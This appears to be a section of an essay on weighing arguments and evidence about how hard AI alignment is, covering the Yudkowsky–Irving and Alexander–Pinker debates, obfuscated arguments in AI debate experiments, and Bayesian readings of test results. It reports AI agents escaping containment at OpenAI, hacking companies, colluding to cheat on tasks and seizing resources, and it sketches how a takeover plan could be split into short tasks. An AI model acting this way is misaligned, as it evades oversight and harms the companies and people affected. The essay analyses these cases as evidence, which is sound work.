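In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at a conference. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, and previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and showed how much they disagreed by how high they held a hand. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight of superintelligent systems.

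A count of essays would put Irving and Yudkowsky on the same side. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he expected superintelligence within two or three years and that the right time to slow down was "now". He thinks the AI companies' mixture of training, oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Because he and Yudkowsky agree about much else, their debate is better than the 2023 project at isolating the question of how hard alignment is.

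In a less friendly exchange, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker in September 2026 to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth, and published an open letter with four arguments instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about live debates, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable.

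Pinker opened by arguing that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he needs to assume only that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, and that nothing makes progress stop just short of human level. He then reviewed Pinker's predictions. In 2022, for instance, Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome their failures at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do this easily.

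This reply weakens Pinker's view more than another argument for AI risk would have, because it tests the view against what he expected to happen. It is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems would not become more intelligent overall. Forecasts about simple sums can't settle the separate question of whether observation and experiment are needed. Neither point is about alignment, since a very capable system could still do what its makers intend.

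Pinker had not changed his mind by late November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins by attacking *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Alexander in which AI exterminates humanity. Pinker points out that Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, and that it was only six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute that part of the scenario.

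The exchange that produced the most agreement was private. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) sent each other statements and revised them until both were ready to stop. They report that each persuaded the other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot". Privacy may have helped, since it is easier to give up a bad argument before anyone else has seen it. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because they had used it in an earlier debate and had not converged. This question may have been easier, since it took for granted that AI risk is worth reducing. It was also about where to spend money and effort, and two people can agree on that while disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

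Herd and cousin_it revised in private and published only their final statements, so nobody else can see which arguments failed along the way. Felgenhauer and Schulte's advocate also searched in private, but Herd and cousin_it each had an opponent watching.

### Answered and unanswered arguments

Irving's interview with Tom Reed contains a good example of what a reply can do. Reed brought up an argument by Rohin Shah, Irving's former colleague at Google DeepMind. Shah argued that companies will mostly train AI systems on tasks that last a week or at most a month, so the systems won't learn to take over the world, which would take longer. Irving replied that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A system could spend a week writing a plan that takes years, then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week.

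After the reply, someone following the exchange would stop relying on Shah's argument unless a defender could show that long plans don't break down into short tasks. A count of the arguments wouldn't show this, because it would add one to each side.

The lack of a good reply to an argument can also be evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose a capable opponent would have a 30% chance of finding a flaw if there were one. If one opponent looks and finds nothing, the odds that the argument is sound go up by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If ten opponents look independently and all find nothing, the odds go up by a factor of about 35.

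The harder people have searched for arguments on their own side, the less an extra one counts as evidence. But if opponents find no flaw in an argument, it counts for more the harder they looked. An unanswered argument can therefore be better evidence than an additional one, but only if someone has really tried to answer it. An essay may have gone uncriticised just because nobody on the other side has read it. A debate helps because it gives a particular person a reason to look for an answer.

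Irving described a case in which even a determined opponent fails to expose a flawed argument. While he was at OpenAI, he hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them, but she could not stop one trick. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right and contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to it.

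Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and they limit how strongly opponents' failure to find a mistake can support an argument. If a fifth of flawed arguments are so tangled that no opponent can find the mistake, the failure of ten opponents favours soundness by about 4.5 to 1 instead of 35 to 1, and further failures cannot raise that ratio above 5 to 1. A short argument that survives criticism is therefore better evidence than a long one that does. The sceptics in the 2023 project had some reason to distrust arguments with many steps, although rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting some correct ones.

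Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for Alexander's idea that debate is an asymmetric weapon. In the original passage, which Vitalik Buterin quotes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Alexander claims that logic "when done right" can prove only true things. Barnes's dishonest debaters were not doing it right, but nobody present could show where they had gone wrong.

Exchanges can also show readers how much of a claim its author will defend. Irving doubts that AI systems which behave well in training will keep doing so in new situations. He recalled a DeepMind model that avoided racist statements when answering factual questions but wrote racist poems after his team had also trained it on poetry. Reed objected that more capable models would not make such a crude mistake. Irving conceded that better models may carry their training over to new situations more reliably. He still held that companies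 should not depend on this as heavily as they do, which is a weaker claim than his example suggests.

### When AI writes the arguments

Language models make arguments easy to produce, so a large number of them is weaker evidence than it used to be, as Felgenhauer and Schulte's model predicts. Fifty competent essays for one side, which once meant that many people had spent months on the question, may now be one person's work from a single afternoon.

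Because models make it easy to search for arguments, a reader can also even out the effort herself. She can have a model put equal effort into arguing that alignment is hard and that it is easy, then compare the results. In the effort model from the first section, equal effort removes the need for any correction, so only the advantage of arguing for the truth remains. That advantage may be small. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 was only moderately more persuasive when it argued for the truth, even on questions with known answers.

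Equal budgets may not produce an equally thorough search for each side's arguments, because models learn from text in which one side has already written more. Suppose there are 40 good arguments that alignment is hard and 40 that it is easy, but people have published 20 of the "hard" arguments and only five of the "easy" ones. If a model reproduces 90% of the published arguments and finds 10% of the unpublished ones, it will produce 20 for "hard" and eight for "easy", even though both sides have the same number of good arguments.

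The reader could ask for new arguments only. In this example she would get an average of 2 for "hard" and 3.5 for "easy", because more of the smaller side's arguments have not been found yet. But it is hard to tell whether an argument is new or reworded. The model may also have picked up a view about which side is right, and may argue less well for the other.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that AI systems can find results that contradict the general opinion in their field, even though they presumably learned from papers that took the hypothesis for granted. But a computer could check that proof, whereas assessing a conceptual argument about alignment requires judgement. Irving says that models are still better at tasks with checkable answers than at ones that require judgement, and expects AI to speed up mathematical work on alignment because computers can check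 proofs.

Having two AI systems argue against each other might help a reader who can't judge the arguments alone. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment that the person who asked for it doesn't understand well enough to correct. According to Irving, though, models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, while people can go on for hours and make hundreds of points. Better models would still face the problem of obfuscated arguments. On alignment, the companies that train the models also have a conflict of interest, because they have a stake in whether people think their methods work.

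### Predictions and test results

Observations can settle disputes that arguments can't, but only if the two sides expect different results. Many worried researchers also expect AI systems to do well on most tests for now. Paul Christiano, for example, expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview. In the same interview, he says he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. At the optimistic end, Pope told the podcast host Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved".

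The table shows what a test result is worth under different expectations. The percentages are invented.

| Chance of passing if alignment is hard | Chance of passing if it is easy | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 1.1 to 1 for "easy" | 3 to 1 for "hard" |
| 70% | 90% | 1.3 to 1 for "easy" | 3 to 1 for "hard" |
| 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 for "easy" | 4 to 1 for "hard" |

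When both sides expect a model to pass a test, a pass is weak evidence and a failure is much stronger. But counting only the failures is inconsistent, because anyone who becomes more worried when a model fails has to become at least slightly less worried when it passes.

The fall in misbehaviour that Leike reported for Anthropic's models probably belongs in the first or second row. Leike would expect this fall if alignment is manageable, but Christiano would also expect it if alignment is very hard. Irving, like Hubinger, gives little weight to good behaviour in systems that people can still supervise. He expects a sharp change once AI systems surpass the people who check their work.

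The worst AI news of 2026 came from outside planned tests. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post published a year after the book of that name, describe AI agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July agents were hacking other companies. They worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. The three writers have an obvious interest in choosing alarming events, but they link to accounts by OpenAI, METR and one of the hacked companies.

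MIRI had predicted in 2025 that superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. These agents were not superintelligent, so they don't test that prediction directly, but their behaviour fits the theory behind it, that AI systems with many different goals will seek resources. The incidents are harder to reconcile with Pope's view that alignment is basically solved, although an optimist could reply that the agents were cheating on tasks, the kind of fault Christiano expects companies to be able to reduce for a while. The incidents also resemble the demonstrations that sceptics in the 2023 project said would change their views.

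How much the incidents should move a reader depends on how she heard of them. If she had picked one system in advance and it had failed, the second row of the table would give 3 to 1 for "hard". But companies ran many systems in 2026, and she would have heard about a serious failure in any of them. With 20 independent systems and the same chances of failure, at least one would fail 99.9% of the time if alignment is hard and 88% of the time if it is easy. News of at least one serious failure therefore favors "hard" by only 1.1 to 1. That figure is too low if the incidents were more serious than an optimist would have expected from even the worst of 20 systems.

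Results like those in the table's last row would be the most useful, and they require tests for which the two sides predict different results. Irving wants small experiments that reproduce a problem he expects with superintelligence, such as a supervisor who is weaker than the system being supervised. In a simple version, researchers train a Go program only against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. An optimist about alignment might accept this result for Go but expect systems trained on human writing to behave differently, and an experiment on such systems could show who is right.

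Irving also wants to use mathematics to study systems that nobody has built yet. He says researchers can't currently prove, even in a simplified model, that any of the oversight methods in use would keep working with superintelligence. The lack of a proof is weak evidence that alignment is hard, because he also says AI companies do hardly any theoretical work of this kind. If Resolution and others search hard for such a proof over the next few years and still can't find one, that will be much stronger evidence.
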